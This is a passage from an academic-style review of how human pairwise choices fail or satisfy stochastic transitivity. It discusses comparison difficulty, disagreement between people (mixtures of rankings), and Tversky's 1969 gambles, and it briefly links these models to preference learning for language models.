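*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether the majority choice reverses. An earlier survey had found evidence consistent with the common-ratio effect in 78% of 143 studies. By the majority test, 41% show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In data from a 2024 experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse each have a prevalence of 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid say the rate is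 lower there partly because earlier experimenters had concentrated on a narrow range of prizes and probabilities where the effect is common. Rates of SST violation may also depend on which options experimenters select, so an average across published studies is weak evidence of how often SST fails in everyday choices.

### How the weaker conditions fare

Human choices satisfy MST more often than SST. SST fails and MST holds in what He and Natenzon call a "robust class of empirical phenomena". In Kattner and Gast's data, about 1% of the triples of paintings and 0.5% of the triples of faces violate MST. But choices among Mellers's three gambles violate both conditions, although Rieskamp and colleagues present them only as a failure of SST. The probability of choosing A over C is 0.51, which is below the smaller of the other two probabilities, 0.59. The majority choices still rank the gambles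 A, B, C, but even that ranking is uncertain because 0.51 is so close to one half.

Clear violations of WST are harder to find. The two violations among the paintings and the two among the faces are no more than chance would produce. Experimenters have had more success with gambles designed to produce violations, as Tversky did in 1969. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) discusses 11 such triples of gambles, which 100 participants compared. Choices in some triples appeared to violate WST, but Birnbaum objects that tests of WST can't properly separate cyclic preferences from a mixture of transitive ones. *Transitivity of preferences* raises the same objection after reconsidering Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals.

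The same problem affects failures of SST in pooled data. Si finds that pooled choices between snack foods and pooled judgments of image similarity both violate simple scalability, and that differences between people can explain the violations well.

Some intransitivity remains after allowing for noise. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* examines loops of options in two data sets, using only loops where people's choices show which option they prefer at each step. In 19% of these loops in one data set and 14% in the other, preferences were nontransitive in a way that no random utility model can explain, whatever its utilities and noise.

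## Do some pairs defeat scores because they are hard to compare?

Suppose people split evenly between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. If the travel agent adds a small cash bonus to the Paris trip, 99% of people choose it over the same trip without the bonus. But the bonus barely affects the choice between the two cities, so only 52% choose Paris with the bonus over Rome.

No set of scores fits these choices. Paris and Rome tie, so they have the same score, and Paris with the bonus should do equally well against both. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies odds of 99 to 1 by even odds and predicts that 99% of people will choose Paris with the bonus over Rome, which is 47 points above the 52% in this example. If the bonus instead raises the score only enough to match that 52%, the model predicts that 48% of people will turn down free money by choosing Paris without the bonus over Paris with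 it. SST fails because it requires at least 99% to choose Paris with the bonus over Rome, but MST holds because it requires only 50%.

He and Natenzon trace the example to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who in 1958 described a consumer torn between two bundles of goods that involve many difficult trade-offs. A small addition clearly improves one bundle, but the consumer still can't decide between the two. In 1965 Luce and Patrick Suppes credited the statistician Leonard Savage with a version about a child who can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out another bicycle, this one with a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still hesitates over the pony. Tversky changed the options to Paris and Rome in 1972.

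### Debreu's records

Debreu raised a related objection in his 1960 review of Luce's book. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) quotes his example, in which the options are a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony by the same orchestra under different conductors. Suppose someone chooses Debussy over either Beethoven record 60% of the time and has no preference between the two Beethovens. The strengths are then 3, 2 and 2, so Luce's axiom implies that they would choose Debussy from all three records 3/7 of the time, or about 43%. By that rule, adding a second recording of the same symphony would turn a majority for Debussy into a majority for Beethoven. It seems more likely that Debussy would stay near 60% and the two Beethoven records would share the rest.

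*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) measures the same error in machine-learning models that use softmax, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to longer lists of options. But in the record example, choices between pairs fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and the problem appears only when all three records are available. The Paris example is stronger evidence against pairwise scores because the problem appears with only two options at a time.

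### Dividing the difference in value by a distance

Henry Halff proposed a model in 1976 that can fit the Paris example:

P(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B))

This is the moderate utility model. Each option still has a single value, u, that stays the same in every comparison. Each pair also has a number, d, which measures how different the two options are and therefore how hard they are to compare. A larger d pushes the choice probability towards 50:50 without changing which option people usually choose. If d is the same for every pair, the formula is an ordinary additive score model.

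The numbers d must behave like distances. They are positive for any two different options, are the same in both directions, and satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The table shows a fit to the Paris example using the logistic curve. The units are arbitrary, so the distance between the two Paris trips is set to one.

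| Pair | Difference in value | Distance | Ratio | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris with bonus over Paris | 4.6 | 1 | 4.6 | 99% |
| Paris over Rome | 0 | 57.4 | 0 | 50% |
| Paris with bonus over Rome | 4.6 | 57.4 | 0.08 | 52% |

The bonus adds the same value in both comparisons, but Rome is 57 times further away, so the bonus has much less effect.

He and Natenzon proved that a complete table of choice probabilities fits this model exactly when it satisfies MST, in the slightly stricter form that they use. It is easy to see why the model implies MST if u is height and d is distance along the ground, so that the ratio is a gradient. Suppose A is higher than B and B is higher than C. The average gradient from A to C through B is at least as steep as the gentler of the two stages. The direct route has the same drop over a distance that is no longer, so it is at least as steep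 as that average. F rises with the gradient, so P(A over C) is at least the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

For the other direction, He and Natenzon build values and distances from any table that satisfies MST:

1. They rank the options by majority choice and use each option's position as its value.
2. They sort the pairs from the most lopsided choices to the least.
3. They set each pair's distance to its difference in value times a factor, which is larger for less lopsided pairs. Tied pairs get one large fixed distance.

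The ratio for each untied pair is then one divided by its factor. These ratios rank the pairs in the same order as their choice probabilities, so some increasing function F converts the ratios into the probabilities.

The distances must also obey the triangle inequality. Including a large constant in every factor ensures this for routes that double back, such as going from A to B through C. The remaining case is the route from A down to C through B. Under MST, the choice between A and C is more lopsided than at least one of the two stages, unless all three are equally lopsided. That stage therefore has a larger factor than the direct route, and the factors grow so quickly that the larger one makes up for any shortfall in the other stage.

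If d does not have to satisfy the triangle inequality, as a distance must, the same formula fits any table that satisfies WST. The triangle inequality therefore separates MST from WST.

The theorem also shows how little the general model assumes. With a hundred options, the model uses 100 values and 4,950 distances to describe 4,950 probabilities, so it loses the compactness that made scores attractive. For an untested pair, it predicts no more than MST does, and MST alone is little help in estimating a table from noisy choices. More precise predictions require calculating the distances from something other than the choices the model is meant to explain.

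### What choices reveal about distance

Choices alone are enough to rank some distances by size. The majority choice in each pair shows which option has the higher value. Suppose A is the best of three options and C is the worst. If people choose A over B more often than they choose A over C, then B must be closer to A than C is. Otherwise people would choose A over C at least as often, because C is worse than B. Every clear violation of SST therefore shows that one distance is greater than another.

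In Tversky and Russo's 1969 experiment, prison inmates in Michigan looked at pairs of rectangles and picked the larger one. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates split evenly between them. A third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it correctly 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. The difference in area was the same in both pairs, so a score for area can't explain why the difference in shape made the second comparison harder.

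Lotteries show a similar pattern. He and Natenzon use data from Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), who adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery until each of 21 students chose the two about equally often. Students chose a new lottery, with a larger prize and a higher chance of winning than the low-risk one, 95% of the time against the low-risk lottery but only 78% of the time against the high-risk lottery. Female túngara frogs choosing between recorded mating calls preferred call B to A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in 69%. This violates SST but not MST, although pooling frogs with different preferences could also produce it.

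For both the lotteries and the frog calls, He and Natenzon compared the ranking of distances inferred from choices with the options' measured attributes. Pairs ranked as closer were also closer in those attributes, by three common measures of distance. This suggests that d reflects real differences between the options, although the check involves only a few comparisons.

With Busemeyer's gambles, changing the sure amount shifted choices much more for the low-risk gamble than for the high-risk one. If F is the normal curve and each gamble is equally far from both sure amounts, the sizes of these shifts imply that the high-risk gamble is roughly eight times as far from the sure amounts as the low-risk gamble is. The high-risk gamble's payoffs vary ten times as much, so the spread of payoffs would be a fairly good measure of distance here.

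We can't infer exactly how dissimilar two options are from people's choices without further assumptions. If people choose one option over another 60% of the time, the two could be similar options with a small difference in value or dissimilar options with a large one.

### Aspects, correlated noise and learning

Several older models are moderate utility models with a particular rule for calculating d. In Tversky's elimination by aspects, people pick a feature at random, with important features more likely to come up, discard every option that lacks it, and repeat until one option remains. Features that both options share can't separate them, so the probability of choosing A over B is the total weight of the features that only A has, divided by the total weight of the features that only one of the two has. In the moderate utility formula, u is the total weight of an option's features and d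 is the total weight of the features that only one of the two has.

If Paris and Rome each have unique features with a weight of 12 and the bonus has a weight of 1, the model predicts that people choose Paris with the bonus over Rome 13/25 of the time (52%). They always choose it over plain Paris, because plain Paris has no feature that the better trip lacks. In Debreu's record example, if Debussy has a weight of 3, Beethoven's symphony has a weight of 2, and the conductors hardly matter, the model predicts that Debussy's share stays at 60% when the second Beethoven record is added. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) showed that the model also follows from giving each feature a random utility, with the ordinary logit model as a special case.

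Thurstone's full law of 1927 already contained a distance, because it divides the difference in scores by a standard deviation that obeys the triangle inequality. The covariance probit model keeps the correlations and unequal fluctuations that Case V drops. If all impressions fluctuate equally and those of Rome are independent of the others, fitting the Paris example requires a correlation of about 0.9995 between the impressions of the two Paris trips. Almost all the noise then cancels when people compare the two Paris trips, but none cancels when they compare either with Rome. Nested logit, another common model in economics, has a simpler rule. It sorts options into groups and sets the distance to at most one for pairs within a group and exactly one for pairs from different groups.

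*Random Choice and Learning* (Natenzon, 2019) treats the noise as imperfect information. In the model, people start with no reason to think one option better than another, receive a noisy signal of each option's value, and choose the option with the highest expected value given the signals. The easier two options are to compare, the more closely the errors in their signals are correlated. With two options, this gives the same formula as covariance probit with equal noise.

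People can learn about two options by comparing them with a third. Someone who can't decide between Rome and Paris with the bonus may notice that Paris with the bonus is clearly better than plain Paris. This is evidence that Paris with the bonus is good, so adding plain Paris to the list can make people more likely to choose the version with the bonus. Natenzon's model can explain this attraction effect, which is impossible if people choose the highest option in a randomly drawn ranking.

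### Difficulty from trade-offs

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, calculate distance from the advantages and disadvantages of each option. They convert every difference between two options into units of value. The difference in total value is the advantages minus the disadvantages, and the distance is the advantages plus the disadvantages. The ratio is therefore

(advantages − disadvantages) / (advantages + disadvantages)

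It equals one when one option is better in every way the two differ, and zero when the advantages and disadvantages balance. The table applies this to three phone plans from their paper, for a customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11.00 | $3.45 | $50.16 |
| B | $32.00 | $1.60 | $50.16 |
| C | $10.95 | $4.45 | $61.46 |

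Plans A and B both save $11.30 compared with C, so a score based on cost gives them the same chance of being chosen over C. But A saves $11.35 on data and costs only five cents more in fees, so its ratio is 0.99. B saves $32.35 on data and costs $21.05 more in fees, so its ratio is 0.21. Shubatt and Yang predict that people will make more mistakes when they compare B with C.

The model converts the ratio into a probability with a curve that has two adjustable numbers, its curvature and the error rate when there is no trade-off. With no curvature and a 1% error rate, the model fits the Paris example. If Paris's advantages over Rome and its disadvantages are each worth 12 times the bonus, the ratio for Paris with the bonus over Rome is 1/25, which gives a 52% chance of choosing Paris with the bonus.

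For lotteries, Shubatt and Yang line up the outcomes of the two options from worst to best and add up the gaps in value between them, weighted by probability. A sure $9 and a 25% chance of $27 with $3 otherwise both pay $9 on average. But the $27 lottery is easier to compare with a 20% chance of $20 and $3.20 otherwise, because the payoffs of the two lotteries follow a similar pattern. If value is proportional to money, the ratio is 0.89 for the two lotteries and 0.36 for the sure $9 and the $20 lottery. For delayed payments, they compare the total each option has paid by each date.

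Shubatt and Yang tested the model on more than 66,000 choices between phone plans or delayed payments, and on over a million choices between lotteries from earlier experiments. Participants faced some problems twice, which showed how often the same person gave different answers. The last two rows of the table show how much of the variation in choice rates across problems the models explain.

| | Phone plans | Lotteries | Delayed payments |
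|---|---|---|---|
| Choice problems | 662 | nearly 10,000 | 1,097 |
| Inconsistent choices, highest ratios | about 5% | 16% | about 5% |
| Inconsistent choices, lowest ratios | over 20% | nearly 30% | about 20% |
| Trade-off model | 36% | 72% | 89% |
| Leading rival model | 34% | 59% | 79% |

The phone plans provide the cleanest test because each problem had a correct answer. Participants chose for a customer with known data usage and could earn a bonus based on the money they saved, so differences in taste can't explain their mistakes. The estimated error rate fell by 26 percentage points as the ratio rose from zero to one, and controlling for the difference in cost did not change this estimate. A model based only on the difference in cost would not predict this pattern.

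The rival models in the table change how people value the options but keep an ordinary logistic curve for the noise. The rival for lotteries is cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities, and the rival for delayed payments is hyperbolic discounting, in which people are most impatient about short delays. The trade-off model clearly outperforms both. It also fits artificial data less well than they do, so its success doesn't come from being flexible enough to fit anything. For phone plans, it only slightly outperforms relative thinking, in which a price difference feels smaller when prices vary more. Combining these two models explains 42% of the variation, so each captures something the other misses.

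These results support the idea of distance more strongly than the exact formula. Shubatt and Yang found that other distance measures fit the phone-plan choices about equally well, but those measures predict errors that people don't make. Suppose option A is 4 points better than option C on a single attribute, while option B is 2 and 3 points better than C on two attributes but 1 point worse on a third. A and B are both 4 points better than C overall. With straight-line distance, people should choose B over C more reliably than A over C, even though only B involves a trade-off.

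### Prices that contradict choices

Comparison difficulty can also explain why people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Most people choose a 94% chance of $4.75 over a 19% chance of $23.50, yet say the second is worth more money. This could not happen if each lottery had one score that determined both choices and prices.

Shubatt and Yang argue that when people can't tell where an option belongs on a list of prices, they tend to place it near the middle. The long shot is hard to compare with sure amounts of money, and its price list runs up to $23.50, so people overprice it. The safer lottery is easier to price. This explanation predicts that people will overvalue the safer lottery instead if they value both lotteries by naming an equally attractive chance of winning $24, because the long shot is then easier to value.

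An experiment with 151 people confirmed this. Participants usually chose the safer lotteries but, on average, priced the long shots higher in money. When they stated values as chances of winning $24 instead, they valued the safer lotteries more highly. Participants were 56% more uncertain about the long shots than about the safer lotteries when pricing them in money, but 16% less uncertain when using chances of winning. A second experiment, with delayed payments, found the same reversal in valuations.

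### Choices that distance cannot explain

All moderate utility models must satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity (MST), but some choices violate it. If the reported choice frequencies for Mellers's three gambles are accurate, no set of values and distances can fit them.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, found a similar problem in repeated choices by individuals. They combined data from Tversky's 1969 experiment and a later one by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober. Of the 26 participants, 7 violated MST but still fit a model in which each choice follows a ranking drawn at random, and 4 of those 7 violated even WST. Chance could account for some of these violations. If they are real, difficult comparisons can't explain them, but switching between several rankings could.

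## Do the failures come from pooling people who disagree?

Suppose three people rank three options as follows, and each of them always chooses according to their ranking.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cat | C | A | B |

Ann and Cat choose A over B, Ann and Ben choose B over C, and Ben and Cat choose C over A. The pooled choice probabilities are therefore 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 2/3 for C over A. This cycle violates even WST, although each person is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the pattern in 1785 as a paradox of majority voting. In experiments that ask many people once each, the pooled frequencies can likewise look irrational even if every participant is rational.

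### The mixture of rankings

In a mixture of rankings, everyone has a complete ranking and always follows it. P(A over B) is then the share of people who rank A above B:

P(A over B) = the sum of w(r) over all rankings r that place A above B

Here w(r) is the share of people with ranking r, and the shares add up to one. The model has no scores and allows any combination of rankings. It also covers one person who follows different rankings on different occasions. Economists call it a random utility model. Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model are special cases, because each set of momentary impressions puts the options in some order.

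A mixture of people who disagree can reproduce the choices between Paris and Rome even if none of them finds the two cities hard to compare. These four groups give exactly the 99%, 50% and 52% in that example.

| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 49% | Paris with bonus, Paris, Rome |
| 48% | Rome, Paris with bonus, Paris |
| 2% | Paris with bonus, Rome, Paris |
| 1% | Paris, Paris with bonus, Rome |

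Nearly everyone here has a firm favourite city, and the bonus is too small to change many people's choices. A population in which everyone is torn between the two cities could produce the same pooled frequencies.

### The triangle inequality

The mixture model still rules out some choice probabilities. Consider the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any ranking makes at least one of them true and at most two. If all three were true, they would form a cycle, and if none were true, they would form a cycle in the opposite direction. The average number of true statements across the population must therefore also lie between one and two:

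1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This condition is called the triangle inequality. Condorcet's example gives a sum of exactly 2, so it is as extreme a cycle as consistent people can produce. No set of values and distances can fit Mellers's three gambles, but a mixture of rankings can, because they give 0.59 + 0.72 + 0.49 = 1.80, which is below 2.

Now suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. WST holds, since all three are above one half. But the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which exceeds 2, so no mixture of rankings fits. Anyone who ranks C above A must also rank B above A or C above B. Only 10% of people rank B above A and only 10% rank C above B, so at most 20% can rank C above A, but 40% choose C over A. Si points out that one person with the ranking A, B, C could produce these choices if A and C were especially hard to compare.

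So neither condition implies the other. Condorcet's example satisfies the triangle inequality but fails WST, while this one does the opposite. WST depends only on whether each probability is above one half, so it doesn't distinguish 51% from 99%. The triangle inequality depends on the size of each majority but doesn't require the majorities to be consistent with a single ranking.

MST is more closely related to the triangle inequality, because every triple that satisfies MST also satisfies the inequality. If P(A over C) is at least the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C), then the sum P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) is at most one plus the larger of its first two terms, and therefore at most two.

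*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) reviews the mathematical results for larger sets of options. For up to five options, a table fits some mixture of rankings exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle inequality, which means checking 20 inequalities for five options. With six or more options, a table can satisfy every triangle inequality and still fit no mixture. The full list has 910 constraints for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. A computer can check a particular table without this list by searching for a mixture of rankings that reproduces it, but the number of rankings also grows quickly, from 720 for six options to 3.6 million for ten.

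### How Si tests for disagreement

Real people are often noisy as well as different from one another. Si therefore asks a broader question: could a population in which each person satisfies simple scalability, with their own scores and their own noise, have produced the pooled choices? If so, disagreement alone can explain why the pooled choices fit no set of scores. The method has three steps:

1. For each possible ranking of the options, find all the tables of choice probabilities that a person with that ranking could have under SST. These tables form a region with flat sides, and its corners are tables that contain only the values 0, 1/2 and 1.
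2. Combine the regions for all the rankings and add every weighted average of the tables in them. Mathematicians call the result a convex hull. A pooled table lies inside it exactly when some population of such people could have produced that table.
3. Measure how far the observed frequencies lie from the hull, and test whether chance could explain the distance.

With up to six options, the hull contains exactly the tables that a mixture of rankings can produce, so adding noise to each person's choices doesn't change what a population can produce. With seven or more options, noise makes additional tables possible. Suppose a person chooses nearly 50:50 between options one or two places apart in their ranking, but almost always picks the higher-ranked one when the options are further apart. These choices satisfy simple scalability, but no mixture of rankings can match them across seven options.

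The statistical test in the third step is difficult because the hull has edges and corners, where the usual bootstrap (resampling the data many times to see how much the results vary) can give wrong answers. Si therefore uses a modified version. In simulations with three options and 100 people answering ten questions each, the test wrongly rejected a population on the boundary of the hull about 5% of the time, as intended. When each of the three probabilities was four percentage points past the boundary, the test correctly rejected the population 76% of the time, or 59% if people always repeated their first answer to a question.

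The method can also show that disagreement alone doesn't explain the choices. Suppose the pooled probabilities are 0.65 for A over B, 0.65 for B over C and 0.1 for A over C. The majority choices form a cycle, so a shared ranking with some difficult comparisons can't explain them. The sum in the triangle inequality is 2.2, so disagreement alone can't explain the probabilities either. Si shows that two people with different rankings can produce this pattern if each finds some pairs especially hard to compare. When people can both disagree and find some pairs hard to compare, the sum can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5.

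### Snacks and distorted images

Si applies the method to two experiments from 2018. In John Clithero's, 31 people chose which of two snacks they would rather eat at the end of the session. Each person saw every pair of 17 snacks once, which gave 4,216 choices. In an experiment by Ekta Prashnani and colleagues, people looked at a reference image and chose which of two versions was more similar to it. The experiment used 40 reference images, each with 16 versions including the original, and collected 40 answers for every pair of versions, or 192,000 in total.

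The table shows how often sets of three and five options failed each condition. The last two rows show how often tables filled with random probabilities would fail.

| Data | SST | MST | WST | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, sets of three | 41.8% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Snacks, sets of five | 99.0% | 57.7% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Images, sets of three | 29.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
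| Images, sets of five | 92.6% | 24.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Random, sets of three | 75% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Random, sets of five | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

KitKat, M&M's and fruit snacks are one of the snack triples that violate SST. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. SST requires the last figure to be at least 84%. It could be lower because KitKat is harder to compare with fruit snacks than with other chocolate. But a population in which nobody finds any comparison difficult could give the same figures:

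| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

Most people prefer KitKat to M&M's, but they disagree about whether chocolate is better than fruit.

Another triple forms a cycle. People chose M&M's over fruit snacks, fruit snacks over Reese's, and Reese's over M&M's, each 58% of the time. A single ranking shared by everyone can't explain this, however difficult the comparisons are, but a milder version of Condorcet's example can.

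For the images, Si also tested whether chance could explain the mixture model's few failures. Si used half the data to find sets that failed and the other half to test them, so that no set was chosen and tested on the same answers. The test rejected the model for one of 22,400 triples and 66 of 174,720 sets of five.

### How strong is the case for disagreement?

Si concludes that disagreement explains both experiments better than comparison difficulty does. A mixture of rankings fits more of the real data than WST, even though WST accepts more random tables, so flexibility doesn't explain the mixture's success. The mixture also fits the data more often than MST, but MST makes much more specific predictions. With five options, MST accepts only 0.5% of random tables, while the mixture accepts 4.8%.

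Chance may account for some of the failures of SST, MST and WST. The snack percentages come from 31 people, so 58% is 18 people, less than one standard error from an even split. The cycle between M&M's, fruit snacks and Reese's could easily be an accident. The shortfall for KitKat is larger, at 23 points, or about two standard errors if the choices are independent. But this is one triple out of 680, and among that many, some shortfalls of this size could occur by chance. Si tests the mixture model against chance but reports only raw failure rates for the other conditions. Si notes that researchers still lack a test for those conditions that is reliable in all cases.

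The mixture's perfect record on the snacks is also weaker evidence for it than it seems. Each person answered every pair once. Someone whose answers to the three pairs in a triple are consistent contributes either one or two to the sum in the triangle inequality, so the average can fall outside those limits only if enough people gave cyclic answers. The result therefore shows mainly that few people contradicted themselves, which would also be true if they agreed on a ranking and found some comparisons harder than others.

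Passing the mixture test can't rule out comparison difficulty. With up to five options, any table that satisfies MST also fits a mixture of rankings, so disagreement can produce any pattern that the moderate utility model can. Si's results show that disagreement is enough to explain these choices, but they don't establish that it is the correct explanation.

For the snacks, a separate task provides more direct evidence. Clithero asked the same 31 people whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar, and repeated each question ten times. The table shows their answers about fruit snacks and M&M's.

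| Answers in all ten repetitions | People |
|---|---|
| Prefer fruit snacks to 3 Musketeers, but not M&M's | 9 |
| Prefer M&M's to 3 Musketeers, but not fruit snacks | 6 |
| Prefer both to 3 Musketeers | 7 |
| Prefer neither to 3 Musketeers | 4 |
| Gave mixed answers | 5 |

Fifteen people thus had clear and opposite preferences between fruit snacks and M&M's. A statistical test also rejected the idea that everyone preferred the same snacks to 3 Musketeers (p < 0.001). Remembering their earlier answers may have made people look more consistent, but it can't explain why they disagreed with each other. The image experiment has no comparable evidence, so people may see distortions differently, or they may see them alike and find some pairs hard to judge.

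Disagreement between people can't explain all the evidence that some options are harder to compare. In Shubatt and Yang's experiment with phone plans, people who faced the same choice twice changed their answer more often when the trade-off was harder. If people had only disagreed with one another, each person would have given the same answer both times.

### Separate scores for separate groups

If disagreement is the problem, one remedy is to keep the scores but give each group its own. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, write the model as a weighted average of several Bradley-Terry models:

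P(A over B) = w₁F(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + w₂F(u₂(A) − u₂(B)) + …

Here F is the logistic curve, w₁ is the share of people in group 1, and u₁ gives that group's scores. Statisticians call the groups latent classes if the data don't show who belongs to which. In mixed logit, a related model common in economics, the scores vary continuously from person to person, and the analyst estimates their distribution.

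Pooling two groups that disagree about fruit snacks is enough to reproduce the KitKat example. Suppose that KitKat scores 1.66 points higher than M&M's in both groups. Fruit snacks score 4 points lower than M&M's for 59% of people and 4.5 points higher for the other 41%. The pooled probabilities are then 0.84 for choosing KitKat over M&M's, 0.58 for M&M's over fruit snacks, and 0.61 for KitKat over fruit snacks, as in the experiment. No single set of scores fits these pooled probabilities, even though each group follows an ordinary additive score model.

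The simplest case is when the analyst already knows the groups. Kattner and Gast fitted separate scores for men and women who judged faces, and the misfit disappeared. For latent classes, a common method is expectation-maximisation, which starts with a guess at each group's scores. It then uses each person's choices to calculate how likely they are to belong to each group, and refits the scores with people weighted by these probabilities. It repeats these two steps until the scores settle. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes similar methods for training language models. These methods infer types of user and train a separate version of the model for each type.

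With two groups and 17 snacks, this approach needs only 33 numbers, compared with 136 probabilities for a full table. It can also predict choices between untested pairs. But fitting it is less reliable than fitting a single Bradley-Terry model, because the total log-probability of the choices can have many peaks instead of one, so different starting guesses may lead to different groups. Fang and colleagues call these models "notoriously difficult to analyze" and describe the methods for fitting them as mostly empirical.

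### Why pairs often hide the groups

A more basic problem is that different populations can produce the same table. Suppose half the people rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50:50. The same happens if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A, or if everyone chooses at random. No amount of pairwise data can distinguish these populations unless it shows which answers came from the same person.

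This is common because there are more unknowns than choice probabilities. Three options have six possible rankings, whose shares add up to one, so there are five unknown shares but only three choice probabilities, one for each pair. With five options, there are 119 unknown shares and ten probabilities. In a related result, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who gave each answer, no method that fits a model by minimising an average error, such as maximum likelihood, can consistently estimate how much the score difference between two options varies across people.

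Stronger assumptions can make the groups recoverable. With two Bradley-Terry groups and n options, there are 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 free scores for each group, and the size of one group. Four options give seven unknowns but only six pairwise probabilities, while five give nine unknowns and ten probabilities, so a unique answer becomes possible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, 2022) settled a question that had been open for years when they proved that, with five or more options, the full table of probabilities almost always determines both groups' scores and sizes.

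"Almost always" allows for exceptions, such as two groups of equal size with exactly opposite scores, where every pair splits 50:50 whatever the scores are. Exact symmetry is unlikely in practice, but populations close to it produce nearly identical tables, so a small sampling error could lead to very different estimates of the groups. The theorem also assumes that the choice probabilities are known exactly, and it covers only two groups.

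The literature on language models sometimes overstates the problem. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that pairwise choices can't identify the distribution of preferences among different people, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Their claim is right if any mixture of rankings is possible, but it contradicts the theorem for two Bradley-Terry groups. Several pairwise choices from the same person also show which preferences go together, so complete rankings aren't the only solution. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier methods that use such choices to recover the groups. If each person chooses the best of three options instead of two, the same result for two groups holds with only four options.

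Asking someone the same question just twice provides information that pooled choices lack. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares how often two people disagree with how often one person gives two different answers. The table shows three populations whose choices all split 50:50.

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
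|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 0% |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 20% | 50% | 32% |
| Everyone chooses A 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |

The gap between the two columns measures lasting disagreement. It equals twice the variance of people's individual probabilities of choosing A, so it's zero if everyone has the same probability. If people repeat their first answer from memory instead of deciding again, the gap overstates how much they disagree.

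Repeating questions still can't separate random changes of mind from an inability to decide, because people who have no preference but must pick something may pick at random. Saravanan and colleagues show that allowing people to abstain reveals how common such answers are. An experiment that offered this option and repeated its questions could estimate both lasting disagreement and indecision. The public data from the image experiment can't support this analysis, because they contain only forced choices and don't identify who gave each answer.

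## Are one person's preferences ever cyclic?

Disagreement between people can't explain a cycle in one person's choices. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky tried to produce such cycles. He asked whether, and under what conditions, an experimenter could get people to violate transitivity reliably, not whether preferences are transitive in general.

### Tversky's five gambles

Each gamble had a single prize, and a player who did not win it got nothing.

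| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Students saw each gamble on a card that gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. They could easily see a 25-cent difference between two prizes, but a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning was hard to judge. Tversky expected some students to ignore this small difference when two gambles were neighbours in the table, and to choose the one with the larger prize. He expected the same students to choose E over A, because the chances of winning differed more clearly between those two gambles.

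In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbours and three times between A and E. Tversky kept the eight who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually took E over A. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs. Tversky mixed in choices between other gambles to make earlier answers hard to remember. At the end of each session, the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

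For six of the eight students, the majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky expected. The table shows how often participant 1 chose the row gamble over the column gamble.

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| B | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| C | | | 80% | 60% |
| D | | | | 85% |

This student chose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E at least 75% of the time, but chose E over A 85% of the time. Another student explained the pattern afterwards as taking the larger prize when two gambles differed little and the better chance of winning when they differed a lot. When Tversky asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

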